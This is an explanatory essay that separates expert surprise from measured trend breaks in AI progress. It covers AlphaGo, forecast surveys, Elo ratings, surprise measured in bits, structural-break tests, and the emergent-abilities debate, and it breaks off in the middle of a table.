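# Expert Surprise and Measured Trend Breaks at AI Milestones

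## Two meanings of "sooner than expected"

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a computer program from the London company Google DeepMind, won all five games of a formal Go match against Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion at the board game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described the win as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and people have repeated the claim that AlphaGo won a decade early ever since.

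"Sooner than expected" can mean earlier than people predicted or earlier than a trend in the data would suggest. When the news about AlphaGo came out, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf wrote in *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* (2016) that he had expected to wait at least five more years, and more likely ten. To compare AlphaGo with the trend instead, one could use computer-go.info's data. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots the strength of the best programs year by year, and a line drawn through the points up to 2015 could be extended until it reaches professional strength. AlphaGo was ten years ahead of the trend if the line reaches that level in 2025, but only two years ahead if it does so in 2017, regardless of how surprised the experts were.

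Expert surprise is a clash with opinion, in which an outcome occurs that forecasters had given a low probability or expected much later. A measured trend break is a clash with data, in which a series departs from its earlier course by more than the ordinary scatter of its points explains. Because a trend break depends only on measurements, it would exist even if nobody had made a forecast.

The AlphaGo claim can be read either way. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written by DeepMind's co-founder ten years later, makes the claim about a different match, the March 2016 win over the world champion Lee Sedol, which it says came a decade earlier than "many experts" thought possible. Lee was a much stronger player than Fan, so a careful forecaster might well have given the two wins different dates. Google DeepMind also calls the win over Lee "a decade ahead of its time" without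 mentioning experts, so that phrase could refer to expert opinion or to a gap from a measured trend.

### Benchmarks, forecasts and extrapolations

To graph progress, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A standard one in the 2010s was a collection of about fifty Atari video games. Researchers trained a fresh copy of the same learning program on each game, using the same settings every time. They scored each copy on a scale where 0 was random play and 100 was the level of a professional game tester. They usually summarized the results with the median across games, because a few very high scores can pull up the mean.

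An extrapolation fits a line to a series of such scores and extends it to a future date. A forecast is a person's stated view of what will happen, and it can rest on a graph, on long experience or on a hunch. Sometimes one prediction is both. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) looks back at a prediction that the best median Atari score would be between 300 and 500 percent at the end of 2017. Miles Brundage, who researches AI progress and policy, extrapolated that range by extending the plotted trend by eye, starting from a 2016 record of about 150 percent. It became a forecast that could count against him when he attached 80 percent confidence to it and published it.

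The difference matters most in hindsight. It is still possible to work out where a line through the Go results of 2014 would have led, and anyone who picks the same points and the same type of curve will get the same answer. But nobody can go back and ask the Go experts of 2014 what they thought. Unless someone wrote their opinions down at the time, only memories are left, and memories of what one expected are easy to bend once the result is in. (Kierulf's ten years is a recollection of this sort, though an honest-sounding one.)

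It also matters who made the forecasts. Specialists know their field, but predicting it is a separate skill. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave the name to roughly the top 2 percent of their volunteers in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They earned it mostly on questions about world politics and economics, and few of them were AI researchers. An AI result may therefore surprise superforecasters but not specialists, or the reverse, so "the experts were surprised" means little unless we know which experts.

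### Training compute and learned methods

Brundage's Atari forecast came true because a system called Ape-X reached a median of 434 percent, comfortably inside his range. But Ape-X used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems had. The best score he could find among systems with resources like those of 2016 was 223 percent, from one called Rainbow. The forecast would have failed if he had counted only those systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped him judge the outcome, remarked that comparing Ape-X with its predecessors partly measures "the availability of resources to AI researchers".

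Researchers call this computing work compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a system, as the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve its results. The finished system then needs more compute each time it plays a game or answers a question. During the match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips just to choose its moves, by computer-go.info's count. Training could cost much more. *Interpreting AI compute trends*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated that the computing for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million, including trial runs, and that the cost of the largest AI experiments was then growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

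When spending rises like that, it can be enough on its own to make scores rise faster. An input-adjusted trend is meant to remove this effect by correcting the performance trend for the computing power, data or effort behind each result. A system can be well above the plain trend and still be on the adjusted one.

Programs also differ in where their skill comes from. In a hand-built program, people write the knowledge in. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on its designers' chess expertise. A learned program starts with little or no skill and acquires it from examples or practice. Nearly all learned programs now use a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two kinds of network, "policy networks" to pick out promising moves and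 "value networks" to judge positions. The networks learned from the games of human experts, and then AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and began from random play.

The distinction between hand-built and learned systems isn't sharp. Brundage pointed out in February 2016 that AlphaGo's search still used some hand-crafted features, and that people with Go expertise had designed its training. Still, the balance had moved a long way towards learning. A method shift is a change like this, in which one leading approach in a field gives way to another.

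A change of method may cause both surprises and trend breaks. Experts who spent years on the old approach may judge how far away a milestone is by how fast that approach was improving. Kierulf, for example, conceded that he had been wrong to think Go programs would need more Go-specific methods. A line fitted to the old approach's results may also fail to predict the new approach's results. But a change of method doesn't always break the trend, because the new method may start out worse than the old one, catch up gradually and pass it without a visible kink in the record.

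### The Elo rating

"Beat a professional" is a poor unit for a graph. It is a threshold, and a program is on one side of it or the other. For games, the usual finer scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every player has a number, and what counts is the gap between two players' numbers. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score in one game is

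1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Where draws don't occur, or hardly ever, this is just the probability of winning.

For a player with a 200-point lead, −D/400 is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1.316 gives 0.76, so the stronger player should win about 76 of every 100 games and the weaker one about 24. The official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), also lists 0.76 for that lead. Equal players get 0.5 each, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91.

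Ratings move when results differ from these expectations. After an event, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings can change. *Basic Rating Formulae* (Orr, 2012) gives the example of a player rated 2000 who beats an equal and then draws with someone rated 2200. Her expected score was 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, and she scored 1.5. With K at 40, she gains 40 × 0.76, or about 30 points.

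Ratings are useful for studying trends because a 200-point rating gap means the same winning share among beginners as among champions. One can therefore measure how many points a year the best programs used to gain, and check whether a new program gained many years' worth at once.

Ratings can only compare players in the same pool, meaning that they have played one another or have opponents in common. computer-go.info had to mix human ratings from several national and online systems, and lists this as one of the weaknesses of its data. A perfect score also can't be converted into a definite number of points, because it is compatible with any large enough lead; FIDE's table enters it as a notional 800. By the formula above, a player only 200 points stronger would win five games out of five about one time in four. AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui is therefore good evidence that it was the better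 player, but very weak evidence of how much better. Estimating the gap requires other games against other opponents.

### Why the question arose

This matters beyond computer games because it bears on a larger argument about whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave arguments in 2008 for expecting a fast and discontinuous rise. Others expected existing trends to continue up to human level and past it.

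In 2015 AI Impacts began collecting historical cases in which a technology had jumped ahead of its past progress. One motive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), was that people disagreed about whether AI would make such a jump, and history might help settle the question. The project advertised a reward of $50 to $500 for each good case, Hsu reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

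How people should prepare depends on whether AI progress is steady or comes in a leap. A steady rise gives a society time to adapt. AI Impacts reasoned that if advanced AI came in one large leap, it would be more likely to shift power, to come sooner than predicted and to be dangerous. It would then be more useful for researchers to look for ways to prepare, or to get some warning, than to calculate when present trends reach human level. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts rated the default chance of a leap as quite low. It found the arguments for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability) as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Only two of the 38 historical trends it had collected by 2020 were about AI, one on chess programs and one on image recognition. Neither had a substantial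 leap, though Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, acknowledged that two isn't very many.

"Abrupt" and "fast" mean different things, because a curve can climb very steeply without a break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses this distinction to argue that many of Yudkowsky's original arguments can also support a rise that is fast and continuous.

The word "expected" causes even more confusion. AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as abrupt progress "far above what one would have expected by extrapolation", so the expectation comes from a fitted line. On the same page, AI Impacts mentions human surprise separately, as something a discontinuity makes more likely. In looser discussion, people confuse the two and treat an expert's surprise as proof that a trend has broken. They do so partly because the claims were seldom precise enough to check. In *Modeling progress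 in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that theories about the pace of AI rarely had enough detail for anyone to test their assumptions or extrapolate from them. When AlphaGo's win became public a few weeks later, he considered what experts had said separately from where the Go trend had been heading, and thought the win somewhat less sudden than the headlines suggested.

This raises three questions. What counts as an expert surprise or a trend break? How often has each occurred in AI? And for predicting the next gains, is it more useful to know that the experts were wrong or that the trend has broken?

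## What it means for experts to be surprised

How surprising an event is to someone depends on the probability they gave it beforehand. If one researcher had put 60 percent on a program beating a Go champion by 2016 and another had put 2 percent on it, only the second would have had much reason to be surprised when it happened in March of that year. An expert surprise therefore requires both an outcome and a probability that an expert stated before it.

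The probability is usually the hardest part to establish. A passing remark like "at least ten years away" doesn't give one, since the speaker might think an earlier arrival has a 30 percent chance or a 1 percent chance. An elicited forecast is better because it is given in advance, in answer to a question with fixed terms. According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts has collected thousands of these forecasts from AI researchers, in surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

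A complete forecast of when a milestone will happen is a curve that gives, for every year, the probability that it will have happened by then. The median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50 percent. Respondents don't fill in a whole curve on a questionnaire, so AI Impacts asks each researcher for three points and fits a smooth curve to them.

### Grades of surprise, and a measure in bits

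People say "it surprised the experts" about both minor and serious misses. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2055. If it arrives in 2033, she has missed her median date, but she thought an arrival that early was almost as likely as not. An arrival in 2027 is a more serious miss, because it falls outside the interval from 2028 to 2055, to which she gave 80 percent. Still, even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will, on average, see one outcome in five fall outside such an interval, and one in ten fall before it. The most serious miss is an outcome to which she gave almost no chance, say 1 percent or less. A single outcome like that is decent evidence that her forecast was wrong, because bad luck is a poor explanation for it.

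A finer scale measures surprise in bits. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened,

surprise = −log₂(p)

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, which has a 50 percent chance. Two heads in a row have a 25 percent chance and carry 2 bits. An event with a 7 percent chance carries about 3.8 bits, because 1 divided by 0.07 is about 14.3, which is roughly 2 to the power 3.8. That is a little less surprising than four heads in a row. An event with a 1 percent chance carries 6.6 bits. The surprises of independent events add up.

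When a milestone arrives early, p is best defined as the chance, read from the forecaster's curve, that it would arrive by that date. If p were the chance of arrival on that exact day, almost any arrival would count as a shock, because any single day is very improbable.

Surprise measured in bits is least reliable when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If someone gives an event a probability of zero, their surprise when it happens is infinite. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The survey asked some researchers for the chance that machines could do every human occupation within ten years, and their median answer was 0 percent. Taken literally, this means at least half of them would be infinitely surprised if it happened, but many probably typed zero to mean "very unlikely". The curves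 that AI Impacts fitted to the answers can also be wrong at their ends. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought an event was 90 percent likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. If 150 years passed without the event, the surprise would be 3.3 bits according to the respondent's own answer, but more than 12 according to the curve.

### Why one early arrival proves little

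A milestone almost never arrives exactly on a forecaster's median date. Even if her medians are perfectly calibrated, about half of her milestones will arrive early. One early arrival is therefore weak evidence about her judgment, just as one toss is weak evidence about whether a coin is fair.

Many misses in the same direction can suggest bias, a steady tendency to err on one side. If the median forecasts were good, ten unrelated milestones would all arrive before their median dates only once in 1,024 tries, and eight or more of the ten would arrive early about 5 percent of the time. Suspecting bias becomes reasonable at around eight early arrivals out of ten.

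This arithmetic assumes that the milestones are unrelated, but in AI they often aren't. One better training method can bring ten milestones forward together, and the ten misses are then closer to one miss counted ten times. Late arrivals also get less attention, because companies announce when a system passes a test, but no one announces when a forecast's median date passes without the milestone being reached. A fair count therefore has to start from the full list of forecasts.

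Recent results show both patterns. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a set of forecasts for 2025 that were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Todd's three groups were all judging the same 18 months, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

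### Hard cases

Often nobody asked experts to forecast a milestone before it was reached. Brundage noted in 2015 that there had been at least nine surveys about the future of AI, but that prediction efforts typically focused on human-level AI rather than particular achievements. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported an AI Impacts survey that did ask about 32 particular achievements, but the 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016, a couple of months too late to forecast the match against Lee Sedol. Without a prior probability, we can't tell how large a surprise was, but we also can't assume there was none.

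Sometimes the evidence of surprise is a quote from one expert. That expert's surprise may be real but not shared by others, and its size depends on which expert was chosen. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about when machines could do all tasks or all occupations, and found that a quarter of the researchers gave it less than a 1 percent chance by 2048 while another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. If it happened by then, a researcher in the lowest quarter would report a surprise of more than 6.6 bits, and one in the highest quarter would report less than three quarters of a bit.

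When experts disagree that much, any single probability for the group depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose half of a group says 1 percent and half says 60 percent. The average probability is 30.5 percent, which gives a surprise of only 1.7 bits if the event occurs, but the members' individual surprises average 3.7 bits. Adamczewski found a similar split in real data for the years 2080 and 2100. One big cluster of researchers thought the automation of all occupations nearly impossible by then and another thought it nearly certain, so an average in the middle describes the views of very few of them.

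Researchers' forecasts can also differ by where they come from. Grace and colleagues reported that in the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Researchers may not realize how far apart they are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when this would happen, and only 10 percent answered "a lot".

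Experts may also misremember how surprised they were. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to believe they had thought it more likely than they did. If a forecaster gave an event a 10 percent chance but later remembers giving it 30 percent, her remembered surprise is 1.7 bits instead of 3.3. People can also exaggerate their surprise, since an unexpected result makes a better story, especially for those who built the system.

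The remedy is a written record, which lets readers see how far a forecast has moved. In November 2026, a group of AI forecasters called the speed-up in AI research due to AI itself "very unexpected". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets this beside an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress. He had given a 50 percent chance that, before 2029, AI systems would be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to any human team. By November, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027. This was a change in forecast rather than a surprise about the date, because the milestone hadn't yet arrived.

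Finally, the people who are surprised may not be the people who know most. A laboratory's staff may have watched a system improve for months before its announcement surprises people outside. The outsiders' surprise then reflects secrecy as much as the speed of progress. Outside groups also differ in what they expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in one forecasting survey as roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to surpass people across the board by 2030. The conference authors in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave something similar an even chance by 2047. If it happened in 2035, the forecasting survey's participants could consider it late and the conference authors could consider it early.

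### How question wording moves the answers

Even a proper survey doesn't settle what experts expected, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts tests this by randomly assigning respondents to one of two wordings. Half get the fixed-probabilities wording and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half get the fixed-years wording and estimate the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and (usually) 50 years. Both groups are estimating points on the same curve, so the wording shouldn't affect their forecasts.

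Experts' forecasts depend a lot on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two halves of the 2023 survey on "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast time until a 50 percent chance of this was 17 years among researchers who had to name years and 34 among those who had to name probabilities. In the raw medians that Adamczewski tabulated, the chance by a date 20 years ahead was 50 percent for the first group and 30 percent for the second. All the surveys from 2016 to 2023 have this gap, and nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts averages them.

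The other big gap concerns what machines have to do. Some researchers answered about every task, and others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues give these dates from the combined curves:

| Survey | All tasks: 10% chance | All tasks: 50% chance | All occupations: 10% chance | All occupations: 50% chance |
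|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50 percent dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 104 years apart in the 2022 survey. This is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why the dates differ. They point out that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions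 told them not to. These differences always came together, so the survey can't separate their effects.

AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a median result of 19 years in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. That is much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 from the occupations question. This similarity doesn't show that the tasks answer is right, because the method assumes that progress continues at a constant rate.

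Definitions also change from one survey to another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as doing more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That target is easier to reach than one that includes every task, so someone whose opinions have not changed should give it an earlier date.

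Probability estimates that don't involve dates can also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and asked others for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause this. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists a median of 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the special case. Laypeople's estimates can vary far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost 20 bits of surprise, between two ways of asking.

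A survey answer can look like a probability without being one. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal discussed a monthly survey of experts and superforecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, and pointed out that people had misread an answer about panelists' views as the chance of an outcome. Someone who expects 30 percent of a panel to choose a description doesn't necessarily think the description has a 30 percent chance of being true.

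People tend to report the answers to one version of a question as "what the experts expected". Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for all tasks or all occupations, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both.

The safest check is to calculate the surprise under every wording. Suppose machines could do every task and every job by 2043, twenty years after the 2023 survey. On the tasks question, that would be a surprise of 1 bit for the median researcher who had named years and 1.7 bits for the one who had named probabilities. On the occupations question, it would be 5.6 bits with the probabilities wording and more than 3.3 with the years wording. So whether an arrival in 2043 would surprise the experts depends mostly on which question one consults. An arrival by the end of 2027 would be a surprise of more than 3.3 bits under all four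 versions, because no version's median answer reached 10 percent before 2028.

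## What counts as a break in a measured trend

Whether a trend has broken doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but identifying a break takes judgment. Someone has to choose what to measure, decide what the old trend was, and set how far from it a new point must fall to count as a break. Reasonable people can make these choices differently and reach different conclusions about the same event.

### Jumps and slope changes

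Suppose the best program's score on a test has been rising by 2 points a year. The table shows three hypothetical ways the scores might continue after year 4.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 46 |

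The jump series rises 22 points in year 5 instead of 2. The extra 20 points would have taken ten years at the old rate, so the series is now ten years ahead of trend. It stays ten years ahead because progress then returns to 2 points a year.

In the slope-change series, the yearly gain rises from 2 points to 6 and stays there. No single year looks dramatic, since each brings only three years' worth of progress at the old rate, but the lead over the old trend keeps growing. By year 9 both series have reached 46. Someone who knew only the scores for years 4 and 9 couldn't tell the two series apart, but the natural forecast for year 10 is 52 for the slope-change series and 48 for the other, and the gap widens after that.

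A measured trend can jump without progress becoming faster afterward. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, but about forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. Often a jump and faster progress occur together. In 1987, physicists found a material that superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at a much higher temperature than any known before. AI Impacts measured this as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, but the record temperature also began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace thought the faster rate was the more basic change and the jump was just the start of it.

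### The AI Impacts procedure

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a jump in years. The first step is to choose a metric, and one invention can affect many. A new cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fiber from seeds, may change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what the cleaning costs and how many workers get hurt.

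The choice of metric can determine whether an advance counts as a break. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words. AI Impacts put the cable 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, as Grace points out, so there may have been no progress for long messages.

The second step is to calculate the past rate of progress. For each new point, a researcher judges whether earlier progress was linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and when the current trend began. The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of that trend, not the slope of a line of best fit. One unusually fast step doesn't change the rate used for the next point, but after two in a row AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend.

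The third step is to calculate the size of the jump:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, the last measurement was 600 units, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. This figure depends on the shape of the old trend. If the trend had been exponential, growing by a third of a percent a year (also 2 units when the level is 600), reaching 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the development would be about 81 years ahead.

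AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. The jump series in the table above would only just qualify as moderate. The procedure would miss the slope-change series, because the first fast step is only two years ahead of the trend, and after two such steps it treats the faster rate as the trend. Because the procedure detects jumps, someone who uses it to look for acceleration may wrongly conclude that there was none.

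The last step is to judge whether the departure is robust. A new point can fall decades off a trend line simply because the line was a poor guess, so a researcher decides whether the old trend was clear enough to put the point outside any plausible continuation of it. AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 jumps it counted to be robust. This judgment is subjective, but it serves the same purpose as a measure of scatter in a statistical test.

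Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress can mislead when that progress was very slow. By Grace's account, people took seven thousand years to go from structures 5 meters tall to structures 13 meters tall, and then the Egyptians built the 62.5-meter Pyramid of Djoser. That last jump equals about 43,000 years of earlier progress on a linear trend, and about 11,500 on an exponential one. Both numbers are so large mainly because the jump is divided by a rate close to zero, and neither is a sensible estimate of when the pyramid was due.

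### Testing for a change of slope

For slope changes, the usual tool is a regression with a bend in it:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

Here y is the score, t is the date, a is the level of the line at t = 0, b is the old slope and k is the date of the bend. The term max(0, t − k) is zero until date k and equals the time since k afterwards, so c is the change in slope and the new slope is b + c. The slope-change series in the table fits this equation exactly, with a = 8, b = 2, k = 4 and c = 4. In year 8, y = 8 + 16 + 16 = 40. The two lines meet at k, so the equation cannot represent a jump. To allow one, a researcher adds another constant that applies only after the break.

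Data points scatter around the trend line, so the fitted c is almost never exactly zero. A significance test gives the probability that scatter would produce a bend at least this large if the slope had never changed. Researchers conventionally take a probability below 5 percent as evidence of a real change.

The classic test for a break is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It splits the series at date k, fits a separate line to each part and checks whether the two lines leave much smaller errors than one line through all the data. The usual 5 percent threshold is right only if the researcher chose k before looking at the data. Choosing k where the graph seems to bend most amounts to trying many dates and reporting the best one. If the trend is stable, a test at one preset date gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, while twenty independent tests give at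 least one false alarm 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^20). Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the actual rate is lower than that, but searching for a date can still make noise look like a break.

Choosing k from history doesn't always avoid the problem. The econometrician Bruce Hansen gave the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown in growth only because they saw the slowdown that followed. Hansen (1992) concluded that the ordinary test therefore can't show whether the shock had an effect. The same is true of a test at the release date of a famous AI system, if the system is famous because scores rose when it came out. Boldea and Hall (2025) also warn, in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, that a significant result at a chosen date may come from a change at another date.

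A better approach is to run the test at every eligible date, take the largest result and judge it against a stricter threshold that allows for the search. Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012) did this with quarterly US GDP figures from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27. For a date fixed in advance, scatter alone would produce a value that high less than once in 1,000 tries. Allowing for the search raised the probability to 0.8 percent, and a simulation better suited to limited data raised it to 10.6 percent, so the break was no longer significant. That series had about 200 points, while many AI series have a few dozen at most.

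A trend may also have more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, worked out the theory for several breaks at unknown dates. A researcher first tests whether there are any breaks, then whether two fit better than one, and so on until another break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a threshold of 1 percent for each test when looking for up to five breaks. This keeps the chance of error for the whole procedure at 5 percent or less.

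These methods are weakest at the end of a series, where people most want to use them. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15 percent of a series as candidate dates, because a line fitted to a handful of points is unreliable. In a monthly series covering five years, that rules out the latest nine months as break dates. So a speed-up in AI in 2026 might be real but too recent for the standard tests to detect.

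Fitting a bend to a trend also does not establish that the trend has one. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) dates abrupt changes during the training of language models by fitting three straight segments to a curve and taking the point where the first two meet as the moment of change. This method gives a date for any series, even one that curves smoothly throughout.

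### How scale and data change the verdict

If a series doubles every year (100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600), anyone who fits straight lines to it will find that progress keeps exceeding the past rate. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the same five points lie on a straight line.

A curve can be steeper than exponential, too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) looked at the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship, keeping only those ships that set a new record. With a linear trend up to 1804 and an exponential one afterwards, it found eleven jumps of 10 to 77 years. The largest was the *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two armored warships with an iron hull. But the records also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The formula was

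tonnage = (1 / (c·year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. Measured against this curve, none of the eleven jumps reaches ten years, and the *Warrior* is only nine years ahead.

The jumps are much smaller when measured against the hyperbola, but that does not show they were an illusion. The quantity c·year + d shrinks to zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. No ship can be further ahead of the curve than the time left until that date, so large jumps become impossible by definition as 1869 approaches. The *Great Eastern* is 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, which was the maximum possible in 1858. The hyperbola describes the earlier records well, but it had to fail by 1869, and it is a poor guide to whether the last few ships were unusual.

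Whether a jump counts as a break also depends on where one trend ends and another begins. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it divided them into several.

Breaks are also hard to identify when a trend has few early data points. In the amount of cotton ginned per person per day, innovations in 1747 and 1788 each look like a jump of more than a thousand years, but AI Impacts thinks these jumps could easily come from ignorance about earlier machines. AI Impacts doesn't assess a point with fewer than two predecessors. Even two are barely enough, because a line always fits two points perfectly, which makes it impossible to estimate the scatter.

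Many series, such as the warship series, contain only records. These series can never fall, and one outlier can hide later progress until something exceeds it. In a record-only series of ship lengths, the *Great Eastern* makes progress appear to stop from 1858 to 1899, but without it, ships continue to grow throughout. Records also rise when more people try. If fifty laboratories test their systems where five did before, the best score will probably go up even if the typical system hasn't improved.

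Test scores can also show misleading breaks, because a percentage has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a program gains 191 Elo points a year, which triples its odds of beating a fixed opponent. If it starts with a 1.2 percent chance of winning, its winning percentages over nine years are 1.2, 3.6, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 96.4 and 98.8. On a percentage graph, the program seems to stagnate, take off and stall again, but its rating rises in a straight line. So a "break" is suspect if it consists of a score leaving the floor or flattening near the ceiling.

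Some metrics register progress only once a technology passes a threshold, so years of steady improvement can appear as a single jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times faster than the best ocean liner, and on AI Impacts' measure of carrying a military payload it was 351 years ahead of trend. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but none of that counted until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

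### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about scale dependence in AI concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. These graphs plot scores against compute, not time, so the reported breaks occurred as scale increased.

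Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The same arithmetic applies to any task with L steps that must all succeed:

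| Accuracy per step | All of 5 steps right | All of 20 steps right | Average errors in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
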